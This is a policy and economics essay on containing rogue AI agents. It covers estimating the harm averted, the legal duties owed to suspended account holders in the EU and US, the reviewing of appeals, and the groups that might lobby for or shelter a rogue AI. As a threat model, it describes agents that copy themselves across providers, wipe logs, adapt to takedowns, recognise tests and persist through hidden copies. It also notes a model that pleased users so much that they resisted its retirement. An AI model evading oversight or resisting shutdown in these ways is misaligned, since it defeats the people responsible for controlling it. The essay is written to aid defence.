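The estimate could also be too low. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users feared arrest more than they had five years earlier, and that some booter operators put their businesses up for sale or looked for legal work. A model that counts attacks for a few weeks after each takedown would miss much of this slow deterrence. Police also pass stolen credentials to services that alert the victims, who can then change their passwords before anyone uses the stolen ones. That benefit could last even if the botnet returned the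 next day.

### What carries over to rogue AI

Rebound and displacement probably apply to rogue AI as well. A takedown might remove the agents from one cloud provider and leave copies on another, so the first provider's figures would look excellent. The arithmetic of the example would be the same, but researchers would have much more trouble finding the numbers.

Harm prevented by containing rogue AI is hard to measure partly because there is no baseline. Collier and colleagues could draw a trend through nearly three years of weekly attacks, but rogue AI has produced only a small number of very different incidents, and the public knows about many of them only because the companies involved disclosed them. Even a good series might not help for long, because AI models improve so quickly that how agents behave in spring could be a poor guide to what they would have done in autumn.

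Agents may also adapt faster than criminals. Booter operators took a median of 8 hours to get a newly registered domain working after the first wave of seizures, and 2 hours after the second. Over the same period, the share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%, as operators moved to places where the FBI could not easily seize domains. If agents could make similar changes within hours, an estimate from the first takedown would exaggerate the benefit of the second. Sinkholes would also miss any dormant agents.

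The hardest problem is that rare catastrophes could dominate the estimate. Suppose containing an incident averts $6 million of ordinary harm and removes a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The disaster adds $100 million to the average harm averted. It would add $10 million if the chance were 0.01%, and $1 billion if the chance were 1%. Most of the estimate then depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

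More experience would show only very slowly how likely an uncontained incident is to end in disaster. If n similar, independent incidents pass without a disaster, the chance of one per incident could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a chance above 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 uncontained incidents without a disaster. Estimates should therefore give ordinary losses, which people can measure, separately from catastrophic risk, which for now is a matter of judgement.

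If investigators recover a rogue AI agent's model, instructions and memory, they can estimate the harm it would have done by running copies in a simulated network and seeing what they do when nobody stops them. A hundred runs would give a range of possible outcomes, which no one can obtain for the criminal gang behind a botnet. This method assumes that the simulation is realistic and that the agent behaves the same way even when it might recognise a test. It would probably work better for clumsy agents than for the capable ones that matter most.

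### Records to keep before an incident

Researchers can't reconstruct a baseline after the event if nobody recorded one. Cloud providers and AI companies would need to publish regular counts of harmful agent activity, such as unauthorised logins or accounts that agents opened under false names. The definitions would have to stay the same, because a provider that improves its detector will find more incidents even if the amount of harmful activity hasn't changed. The counts should cover several providers and countries, so that researchers can find comparison groups and notice when harmful activity moves from one place to another.

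One agent may use hundreds of accounts and addresses, and one account may run many agents, so the number of accounts or addresses may not match the number of agents. If providers logged which model was running, who had started it and how much computing power it used, investigators could count agents directly. The logs would have to be stored where the agents can't reach them, since some agents have already wiped the evidence of their attacks.

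Providers should also keep the suspicion score their detector gave each account, including accounts they left alone. Suppose a provider suspends every account that scores above 80. Accounts that scored 79 and 81 were probably very similar beforehand, so the later behaviour of those at 79 suggests what those at 81 would have done. This comparison needs many accounts close to the cutoff. It would fail if the agents worked together, because suspending some of them could change what the others did.

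Loss records should include victims who lost nothing, and should list the largest losses individually because an average would hide them. Providers need equally careful records of containment costs, such as how many innocent customers they suspended and for how long. Without these, even a good estimate of harm averted could not be reliably weighed against the costs of containment.

Finally, responders could write down their forecasts before they act. They would state how much harm they expect over the next month with and without containment, which measurements they will use, and how long they will track them. Fixing the measurements in advance would stop anyone from searching afterwards for a drop that makes containment look effective. An independent body could check the forecast of harm without containment only in cases where the responder decided to wait. By comparing the forecast with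 what the agents did in those cases, it could learn whether that responder usually exaggerates or underestimates the danger.

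## What is owed to people whose accounts are suspended?

A provider that suspends 200,000 accounts to stop a rogue AI will cut off many customers who did nothing wrong. Its legal duties to them affect both the containment cost and its willingness to act. One view is that having to explain and review each suspension makes mass enforcement so slow and expensive that providers are deterred from it. Another is that these duties make mass enforcement tolerable, because customers can get mistakes corrected. In both the European Union and the United States, companies can usually suspend accounts first and review the suspensions afterwards, so the harder problem is reviewing them fast enough.

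### Reasons, complaints and outside settlement in the EU

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how online services treat the material their users store and post. Article 17 requires a hosting service that suspends an account to give the owner a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the provider relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. The provider must send it by the day the suspension takes effect, so the owner has no right to object beforehand.

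The provider owes no statement of reasons if it lacks the customer's electronic contact details, or if the material is deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. Article 17 also doesn't apply when the provider carries out an official order against illegal content. The provider must still tell the customer about the order and how to contest it, but the authority can delay that message. These orders must identify specific items, for example by exact web address, which would make them awkward to use against agents moving through thousands of accounts.

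Article 17 covers only suspensions that the provider bases on illegal material or a breach of its terms. Suspending an account because an agent is running attacks from it probably qualifies. But if a provider closes a whole data centre, most of the customers it disconnects have broken no rule, so it probably owes them no statement. Bystanders might therefore have the weakest rights in the most disruptive cases of containment.

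Under Article 20, online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public, must also let users complain online, free of charge, for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated, and the platform must reverse an unjustified suspension without undue delay. Article 20 sets no deadline in days and doesn't require platforms to lift the suspension while a complaint is pending.

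Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision if a complaint indicates that the user's conduct didn't warrant it. This requirement fits rogue AI badly, because the owner of a hijacked account could truthfully make such a complaint while agents were still using the account. The platform would presumably insist on securing the account first, but the article doesn't cover this case.

Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator, for a nominal fee at most. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, although a platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, so it is of little use to a shop that needs its account back this week. The user can go to court at any stage, but that may not be any faster.

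Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material, but only after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. It doesn't require a warning before suspensions on other grounds, such as a security threat that breaches the platform's terms, so it doesn't rule out mass suspension on those grounds. Article 14 requires providers, including cloud hosts, to enforce their terms proportionately. A customer might use it to challenge an indefinite ban when a week's freeze would have been enough.

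The Digital Services Act is in force, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2026) lists the laws the package would amend or repeal, and the Act isn't among them. The Commission is also conducting a broader "digital fitness check", which the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) thinks could lead to changes to the Act. The Commission plans to adopt the fitness check in early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

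### Thirty days' notice for businesses

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) protects businesses that reach consumers through marketplaces, app stores and social networks. A platform that suspends individual goods or services must give the business its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. A platform that ends its whole service to a business must give its reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

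That notice period is long for a fast-moving incident. If the agents doubled every two weeks, the number of affected accounts would more than quadruple before it ended. But the notice period doesn't apply if the law requires the platform to act sooner, if national law allows immediate termination for an imperative reason, or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms. According to the regulation's preamble, these exceptions can cover malware, fraud and other cybersecurity risks. The binding article doesn't mention those risks, so a platform would still have to show that its case fits one of the exceptions.

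A temporary freeze would probably avoid the problem, because the 30 days apply only to termination. The platform may also keep a restriction in place while it considers a complaint. If it then revokes the decision, it must restore the account and its data without undue delay.

Businesses may lose some of this protection, because the Digital Omnibus would repeal the P2B Regulation. In an informal position paper, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object that the articles on suspensions and complaints would survive only until the end of 2032. They point out that complaints under the Digital Services Act concern only illegal content and alleged breaches of terms. Businesses would therefore lose a quick remedy against technical problems and other measures a platform takes, which could include a broad emergency shutdown.

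None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

### Cloud hosts and AI companies

A customer's rights in the EU depend heavily on what kind of service suspended the account.

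| Service | Statement of reasons | Complaint system and outside settlement | 30 days' notice for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, app store or marketplace | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small | Yes, for those selling to consumers |
| Website where people publish AI models | Yes | Probably, unless the company is small | Usually no |
| Cloud host renting out servers | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |
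| AI model sold by subscription | Unclear | Probably no | Usually no |

A cloud host stores its customers' data, so it owes them reasons for suspending their accounts. It usually isn't an online platform, because it supplies the infrastructure behind a website and doesn't spread the contents to the public. A site like Hugging Face, where people publish models for anyone to download, probably is one. Chatbots and other AI models are harder to classify, since they store what customers upload but mostly generate new material. Legislators finished the Act shortly before ChatGPT came out and didn't specify how to classify such services.

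Suspended customers have the least protection at the companies most likely to contain a rogue AI early. A small business that loses its rented server has a right to an explanation and to a contact channel that isn't fully automated, but usually no statutory right to an appeal. For anything more, it has to rely on its contract and the courts.

### Private companies in the United States

American customers have even fewer rights. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, but they don't bind private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private company doesn't become part of the state merely by providing a forum for other people's speech. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to YouTube in 2020.

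What a company owes therefore depends mostly on the contract. Terms of service commonly let the company suspend an account immediately if it suspects misuse or a security risk, and limit how much the customer can recover. A large customer may have negotiated better terms, but someone who clicked "I agree" almost certainly has not.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives companies further protection. Under its best-known provision, an online service is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and courts have relied on this to dismiss many lawsuits over closed accounts. Another provision protects good-faith efforts to restrict material that the service considers harassing, violent or "otherwise objectionable".

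This protection has limits. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a dispute over scam advertisements, a federal appeals court allowed contract claims to proceed because they rested on Meta's own promises. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court denied the protection to a security company accused of blocking a competitor's programs for anticompetitive reasons. A cloud provider that suspended a rival's AI agents could face a similar accusation. Still, an American company acting in good faith against a rogue AI faces little legal risk from most of the customers it suspends.

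### When the government gives the order

The Constitution applies if officials order a suspension, or if they coerce a company so strongly that the decision is really theirs. Customers who have a protected interest, such as property rights in their stored data, are then entitled to due process, though not always to a hearing before the suspension.

The leading test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which officials had stopped a man's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

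1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. He had been able to respond in writing before the benefits stopped, and he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won.

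For a rogue AI, the test resembles the earlier choice between acting and waiting. Suppose that hearings, like the investigation in the cloud provider example, would take two weeks and always reach the right answer. They should come before suspensions if the delay would only double the containment cost, but after them if it would also cut the share of harm that containment averts from 50% to 40%.

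Courts have long accepted that officials may sometimes act against a threat before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials seize supposedly rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974) is closer to the problem of agents that copy themselves. The Court let officials seize a yacht without notice, partly because someone could have moved or hidden it after a warning.

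The later hearing must be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because he might have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official facing criminal charges. A government that froze accounts for two weeks and took three months to hear appeals would have difficulty defending that delay under *Barchi*, even if the original freeze was justified.

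An order that closed a whole cloud region might not require individual hearings. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that people don't each have a right to be heard when a general measure affects a great many of them. Officials would find that argument harder to make if they had singled out particular accounts as suspicious.

Companies can also ask a judge for permission to act before the other side is heard. A federal court can grant this through a temporary restraining order if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it. In 2014 Microsoft used one to take over more than 20 web domains from No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to control malware. No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service as a result. Microsoft returned the domains within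 days, which limited the damage, but hearing from No-IP first might have prevented it.

### Reviewing a million suspensions

Suppose a provider suspends one million accounts, 5% of the owners appeal, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 10 minutes = 500,000 minutes, or about 8,300 hours.

If reviewers spend six hours a day on appeals, 200 of them could finish in seven working days, while a team of 20 would need about 14 weeks. At $40 an hour, the work would cost around $333,000, or 33 cents per suspended account. Finding trained reviewers at short notice is harder than paying them.

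The workload could be much larger, because more customers will probably appeal if they lose something important. If 30% appealed and each case took half an hour, the total would be 150,000 hours. Agents that have opened accounts under false names might also appeal, and an agent can write a plausible complaint in seconds that takes a reviewer ten minutes to handle. Article 23 allows platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, but that wouldn't help against 100,000 fake customers who each complained once.

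Batch notices save the most work at the start. A provider could send everyone the same description of the incident and add the date and type of suspicious activity on each account. Article 17 requires notices to be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, so this would probably be lawful, whereas a bare reference to "a violation of our terms" would not. But agents that control an account may also read the notice, and a detailed one could help them avoid detection next time.

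Sampling can find mistaken suspensions that customers never appeal. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen suspensions takes about 67 hours and measures the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points. If one detection rule was wrong most of the time, the provider could recheck everybody the rule had flagged. An estimated error rate doesn't show whether a particular customer's suspension was right, so sampling can't replace the complaint system that Article 20 requires.

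Automated appeals are the fastest option. But if the same model, or one trained on similar data, judges both the suspension and the appeal, the second decision may well repeat the original error. Platforms under Article 20 can't rely on automation alone, though they could use it to sort cases. If software prepared half of the 50,000 appeals well enough that a reviewer needed only one minute for each, the total review time would fall to about 4,600 hours.

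The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest providers to publish how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them, and how many decisions they reversed. Reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose 100,000 of the million suspensions were mistakes, and all 50,000 appeals came from those customers. A careless system that reversed only 5% of the appealed decisions would look very accurate while leaving 97,500 innocent people suspended, and a careful team that reversed 90% would look much worse. Reversal rates therefore need to be read alongside a random sample of all suspensions.

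### The wrongful bans at Meta and Discord

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including people who did this work, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Meta never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. As users in the EU, the couple were probably entitled to know the facts behind the decision and to take the dispute to an outside settlement body.

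Athenia Rodney's case is closer to a rogue AI incident because hackers had seized the accounts of her group, JuneteenthNY, before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Suspending a hijacked account can be the right decision, but Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta's staff and still couldn't get the accounts back until the New York Times intervened. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* describes a children's gym in California that needed a television station's help after its appeals failed. As with the Google ban, publicity worked after the ordinary appeal process had failed.

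Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company created to review its moderation, found that Meta's account bans lacked due process, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency*. One member, Michael McConnell, wrote that users often cannot appeal, or find the process opaque or impractical, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). The board also suggested that long but temporary suspensions could sometimes replace permanent ones.

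Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools were responsible for all five bans that the newspaper raised. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks human review would prevent every mistaken ban. Slashdot repeats a 2025 BBC report that a human moderator had apparently checked and upheld a user's ban before Instagram apologised and said the user had done nothing wrong.

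But a 13% improvement doesn't remove the need for appeals. If human staff wrongly suspended 100,000 accounts, tools that made 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly suspend 87,000. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, though the number of signatures doesn't measure how many of the bans were wrong.

At the chat service Discord, the cause was apparently a software fault. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported in July that the fault may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans. Regular sampling might have exposed the problem sooner. If 1% of bans were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful ban, though reviewers would still have to recognise the mistake.

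### Does review deter containment or make it tolerable?

The evidence that these duties deter mass enforcement is weak. Neither EU law nor American contracts generally require a company to hold a hearing before it suspends an account, and the review costs far less than the suspensions. Meta expanded automated enforcement even though it was already subject to the Digital Services Act. But nobody knows how many accounts it would have suspended without the Act, and the duties could hardly deter a company that didn't take them seriously.

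Legal uncertainty may be a better reason to hesitate. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and a cautious lawyer might advise against an emergency measure if its legality was unclear. That would matter most for permanent terminations and for AI services whose legal status is unsettled. A mandatory hearing before every suspension would also be a deterrent, because agents could spread during the hearings.

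The claim that review makes enforcement tolerable has somewhat better support. Meta's critics asked for explanations and human review, which suggests that many of them would accept enforcement if it came with both. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have also found, in research on courts and policing, that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. But nobody has tested whether this holds for a business that loses its income during a rogue AI incident, and an explanation would not replace the money it needs to pay its staff.

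Fast review also reduces the containment cost directly, because the people who lose most have the strongest reason to appeal. Suppose a million suspensions cost customers $100 million in total, and the 5% who appeal bear half of it. If losses build up evenly and those who appeal get their accounts back a quarter of the way through the planned suspension, review saves $37.5 million for about $333,000 in wages. This would lower the social threshold for containment, and probably also reduce the blame the responder feels (b), since the angriest customers would have less to complain about.

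But reviewers who hurry can undo the containment. If 2% of the 50,000 restored accounts still hosted agents, 1,000 accounts would be active again, and if that number doubled every two weeks, it would be back to a million in about 20 weeks. Reviewers handling appeals after a rogue AI incident therefore have to confirm both that the owner is innocent and that the account is clean. If checking the account takes longer, the provider could give the customer a copy of their data while keeping the account frozen.

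## Who would want a rogue AI kept running?

Bystanders want their accounts back, and most would be glad to see a rogue AI gone. But stopping the AI may be a loss for some people, such as its customers, the people it pays, or users who have grown fond of it. If these people organise better than those the AI harms, they will add to the pressure against containment.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group can prevail over a much larger one. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, even those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. This free-rider problem gets worse as a group grows and each member has less at stake.

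Suppose a rogue AI pays 1,000 people $20,000 a year each to run it on their computers, and costs 50 million other people $10 a year each. Writing to a politician takes an hour, worth $15, and changes the chance of a shutdown by 0.1 percentage points. A host who writes protects $20 of income on average, so the letter is worth the time. One of the other 50 million people would gain only one cent on average, so the letter isn't worth it for them. The politician hears only from the hosts, although the AI does $500 million of harm a year and pays the hosts $20 million.

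Olson's theory can also predict pressure for containment. Sometimes one member of a group has so much at stake that it will pay for the whole campaign itself. A bank that was losing $50 million to the AI would demand a shutdown whether or not anyone else did. The theory therefore predicts too little pressure for containment mainly when a few parties gain from a rogue AI and the harm is spread thinly across many.

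### The possible beneficiaries

Customers are probably the largest group and one of the weakest. A rogue AI using stolen computing power could sell ordinary services very cheaply, or sell things that legitimate companies refuse to provide, such as hacking tools. Customers of the ordinary services could complain openly about a shutdown, but they would lose only a discount, while those buying illegal services may value them more but can't easily say so in public.

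People who earn money by hosting the AI or doing jobs for it have more at stake. But agents could recruit them one by one, so they may not know one another, and some may not know that their employer is an AI. Those who find out might keep quiet in case they have broken the law.

Holders of crypto tokens tied to an AI agent fit Olson's theory best. The price of such a token depends on the agent's fame or earnings, so a shutdown could wipe it out. Holders already gather online, and one large investor might pay for lawyers and publicity without help from the others. In late 2024, the total value of a token promoted by Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a human supervisor, briefly exceeded $1 billion. Nervous holders can sell, but the buyers then have the same reason to oppose a shutdown, though with less to lose if the price has fallen.

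Users who are emotionally attached to a system may find it impossible to replace, and they can usually defend it without admitting to a crime. People who believe that AI systems have interests differ from all these groups because they would campaign on the AI's behalf. Olson's theory applies less to them, since people often join moral causes without expecting personal gain. They also may not want a rogue AI kept running, since someone can believe that an AI has interests and still accept that it must be stopped to protect people.

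### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The best evidence on attachment comes from the protests over GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024 that many people found unusually warm. GPT-4o was not a rogue AI, since OpenAI controlled it and could withdraw it at any time. The protests therefore show how users respond to losing a model, but not whether they would defend one that was attacking other people.

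On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its chatbot, ChatGPT, without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Users flooded an online question session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and within days he restored the model for paying customers. He also promised "plenty of notice" of any future withdrawal.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in those first days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some users gave it a personal name and described its removal as a death.

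OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". Supporters also cancelled subscriptions and sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some supporters tried to build their own versions by using the original to train a substitute.

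*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the protests, covers posts on X with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Other figures come from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the campaign's first 14 months.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People choosing GPT-4o each day, January 2026 | 100,000 |
| Signatures on the main petition, October 2026 | 23,930 |
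| Accounts posting with the hashtag | 6,270 |
| Signatures on a petition to publish the model's weights | 472 |
| People at a vigil outside OpenAI's offices | just over 30 |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. The first figure in the table is Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, based on OpenAI's statement that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Supporters objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all, so more people may have wanted it than used it. The groups also overlap, and people could sign the petition without being users.

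Even so, support fell steeply as participation became more demanding, as Olson would expect. Signing a petition takes a minute, but attending a vigil in San Francisco takes an evening and, for most supporters, a long journey. A small number of people can still post a lot and reach a large audience. Wu counted 61,846 posts, almost ten per account, viewed more than 58 million times.

### Why the campaign won once and then lost

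OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so removing it affected a huge number of people at once. By February 2026 most of them had moved to newer models, which OpenAI said it had made warmer and easier to customise in response to the protests. Families had also begun suing OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions. Keeping the model had become less profitable and more embarrassing, though its remaining supporters may have been as attached to it as ever.

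The campaign's demands shrank accordingly. Supporters first asked for the model back, then for OpenAI to publish its weights, and by July 2026 some were asking only for a promise not to delete it. In May they bought a video billboard in Times Square for the model's birthday (TechRadar, *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but some users still refuse to let it die*, 2026). OpenAI continued to sell developers access to some versions but plans to shut down the last main ones on 14 January 2027. Users of GPT-5.6 were making similar complaints by November 2026, when OpenAI set a date for retiring that model too (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

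So attached users won a delay of about six months, which hardly matters for a harmless model. In the earlier example of spreading agents, however, containment stopped being worthwhile for society after a little over nine weeks, so even a temporary concession could let a rogue AI become entrenched. OpenAI would probably have been firmer if GPT-4o had been attacking people, and its current policy on giving developers notice makes an exception for safety concerns.

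A sudden shutdown may provoke the angriest reaction. In Lai's study, 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts were in the first group, and the study can't show that being forced caused the demands. OpenAI could prepare users for GPT-4o's retirement by improving its successors first, but a responder facing a rogue AI would have no time to prepare users and no replacement to offer.

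Some observers saw the campaign itself as a warning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The model wouldn't have needed to plan this. If companies hesitate to withdraw the systems that users love most, those systems will tend to last longer, regardless of what else they do.

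### People who think AI has interests

Wu used an OpenAI model other than GPT-4o to sort the posts by what they asked for. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, about 20% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and about 6% made claims about rights and welfare. That 6% includes claims about users' rights as well as AI's, so the share concerned with GPT-4o's own interests must be smaller. These figures are provisional because Wu has not yet checked how reliably the sorting model classified demands.

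*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on a search through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes a more committed group. These users believed they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted manifestos for it, campaigned for AI rights and saved descriptions that would let it continue on other companies' models. The essay calls most of these relationships parasitic, but one reader suggested in a reply that the users might see themselves as giving "humanitarian aid" to sentient beings. Because the search targeted such accounts, it can't show how common they are.

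People with these beliefs might accept a compromise. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition to OpenAI, cites that commitment as a precedent. A responder could likewise stop a rogue AI and keep one copy offline, which would also help investigators study what it might have done. The responder would have to guard the copy very well, since anyone who stole it could restart the AI.

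### File-sharing sites and darknet markets

GPT-4o's supporters could campaign openly because using it was legal. A rogue AI is more like a service that breaks the law, and users of such services have more often moved elsewhere than protested.

German authorities shut down kino.to, a popular site for pirated films, in 2011. *Catch Me If You Can* compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries, and found that the shutdown did little to reduce piracy because users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites. An earlier paper on the same shutdown, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015), found that the market was afterwards split among more sites, which made it harder to act against. Users didn't need to defend kino.to because the same films were available elsewhere.

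Buyers on darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell drugs, behave similarly. After the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, a successor opened within about five weeks. When police closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, in July 2017, they expected its users to move to its rival Hansa. Dutch police had already secretly taken over Hansa, and they collected information on the buyers and sellers who moved there.

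Some users of illegal services do speak up publicly. Sweden's Pirate Party, which wanted to legalise private file sharing, won 7% of the country's vote in the European elections of June 2009, less than two months after a court convicted four men for running The Pirate Bay. Supporters of Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, campaigned for years against his life sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. But the Pirate Party wanted a general change in the law, and Ulbricht's supporters were defending him rather than asking for the market to reopen. A rogue AI might attract similar indirect support, for example from people who oppose giving governments the power to shut down networks.

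Whether people protest or switch to an alternative seems to depend on how easily they can replace what they lost. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. According to Lai, users showed little interest in switching because many thought of their companion as inseparable from that particular model.

In July 2026, at least two large platforms in China closed the AI companions that users had created, on the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) reports nearly 1,000 complaints and some lawsuits. Many protesters denied any attachment and said they were defending their intellectual property, apparently because they expected ridicule. One woman instead exported 35,000 messages and rebuilt her companion on another service within days. It no longer had any sense of time, but she was happy to have it back. A restaurant owner gave hers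 up, saying that nobody could fight a big platform.

### Sheltering a rogue AI

All this supports the objection that a criminal rogue AI would have few open defenders. Its customers would risk prosecution by lobbying for it, and most could find another supplier. AI companies, which already employ lobbyists, are probably a stronger political force than all the groups considered here.

However, people who can't lobby for a rogue AI can still shelter it by hosting a copy or declining to report one. Olson's free-rider problem is also much weaker for sheltering than for lobbying. A campaign benefits everyone in the group, but a person who hides a copy of a beloved companion, or is paid to host one, benefits personally.

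Sheltering also takes far fewer people than lobbying. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others, they have about a 37% chance of finding all of them when there are 100, and almost no chance when there are 1,000. GPT-4o's supporters couldn't shelter it because OpenAI never released the weights, but if an AI had copied itself onto their computers, they would already have its weights.

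In the earlier model, lobbying raises b, the share of the containment cost that a responder feels as blame, while sheltering lowers e, the share of harm that containment averts. If hidden copies reduced e from 0.5 to 0.25 in the cloud provider example, the social threshold would double from 4% to 8%. So sheltering, unlike lobbying, can make containment less worthwhile even for a responder that ignores public pressure.

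The danger depends on what people are hiding. A saved description of a companion only makes another model talk like the companion, and the company running that model can still switch it off. A full copy of the rogue AI, with its weights, stolen passwords and money, could resume its attacks. Responders could let users who hand over everything else keep their conversations and their companion's description. Attached users would then have less reason to hide a working copy, but responders would have to check the saved text for instructions that could restart the attacks on another model.

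## Do AI companies' interests and lobbying work against shutdowns?

AI companies are far better organised than the users and hosts who might shelter a rogue AI, and they often decide whether to shut it down. They have lobbied hard against general rules that would have made shutdowns easier, and several of those rules ended up weaker or never took effect. It is much harder to find evidence that anyone has lobbied to keep a particular rogue AI running.

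### What a company stands to lose

How much a company loses depends on the containment measure. Ending a test that has gone wrong wastes some computing time. Suspending customers loses sales and trust, as Google found when developers threatened to keep its models away from their main accounts. Withdrawing a leading model is much worse, because every customer needs a substitute at once and rivals have one ready.

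A company that holds back its models can also fall behind its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. He was answering a critic, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he also concedes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI nevertheless paused its training after the Hugging Face breach.

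Competition makes withdrawal look more expensive to the company than it is to society. Suppose withdrawing a model for two weeks costs customers $20 million and costs the company $60 million in profit, of which $50 million goes to its rivals. The rivals' gain offsets most of the company's loss, so the containment cost is

$20 million + $60 million − $50 million = $30 million.

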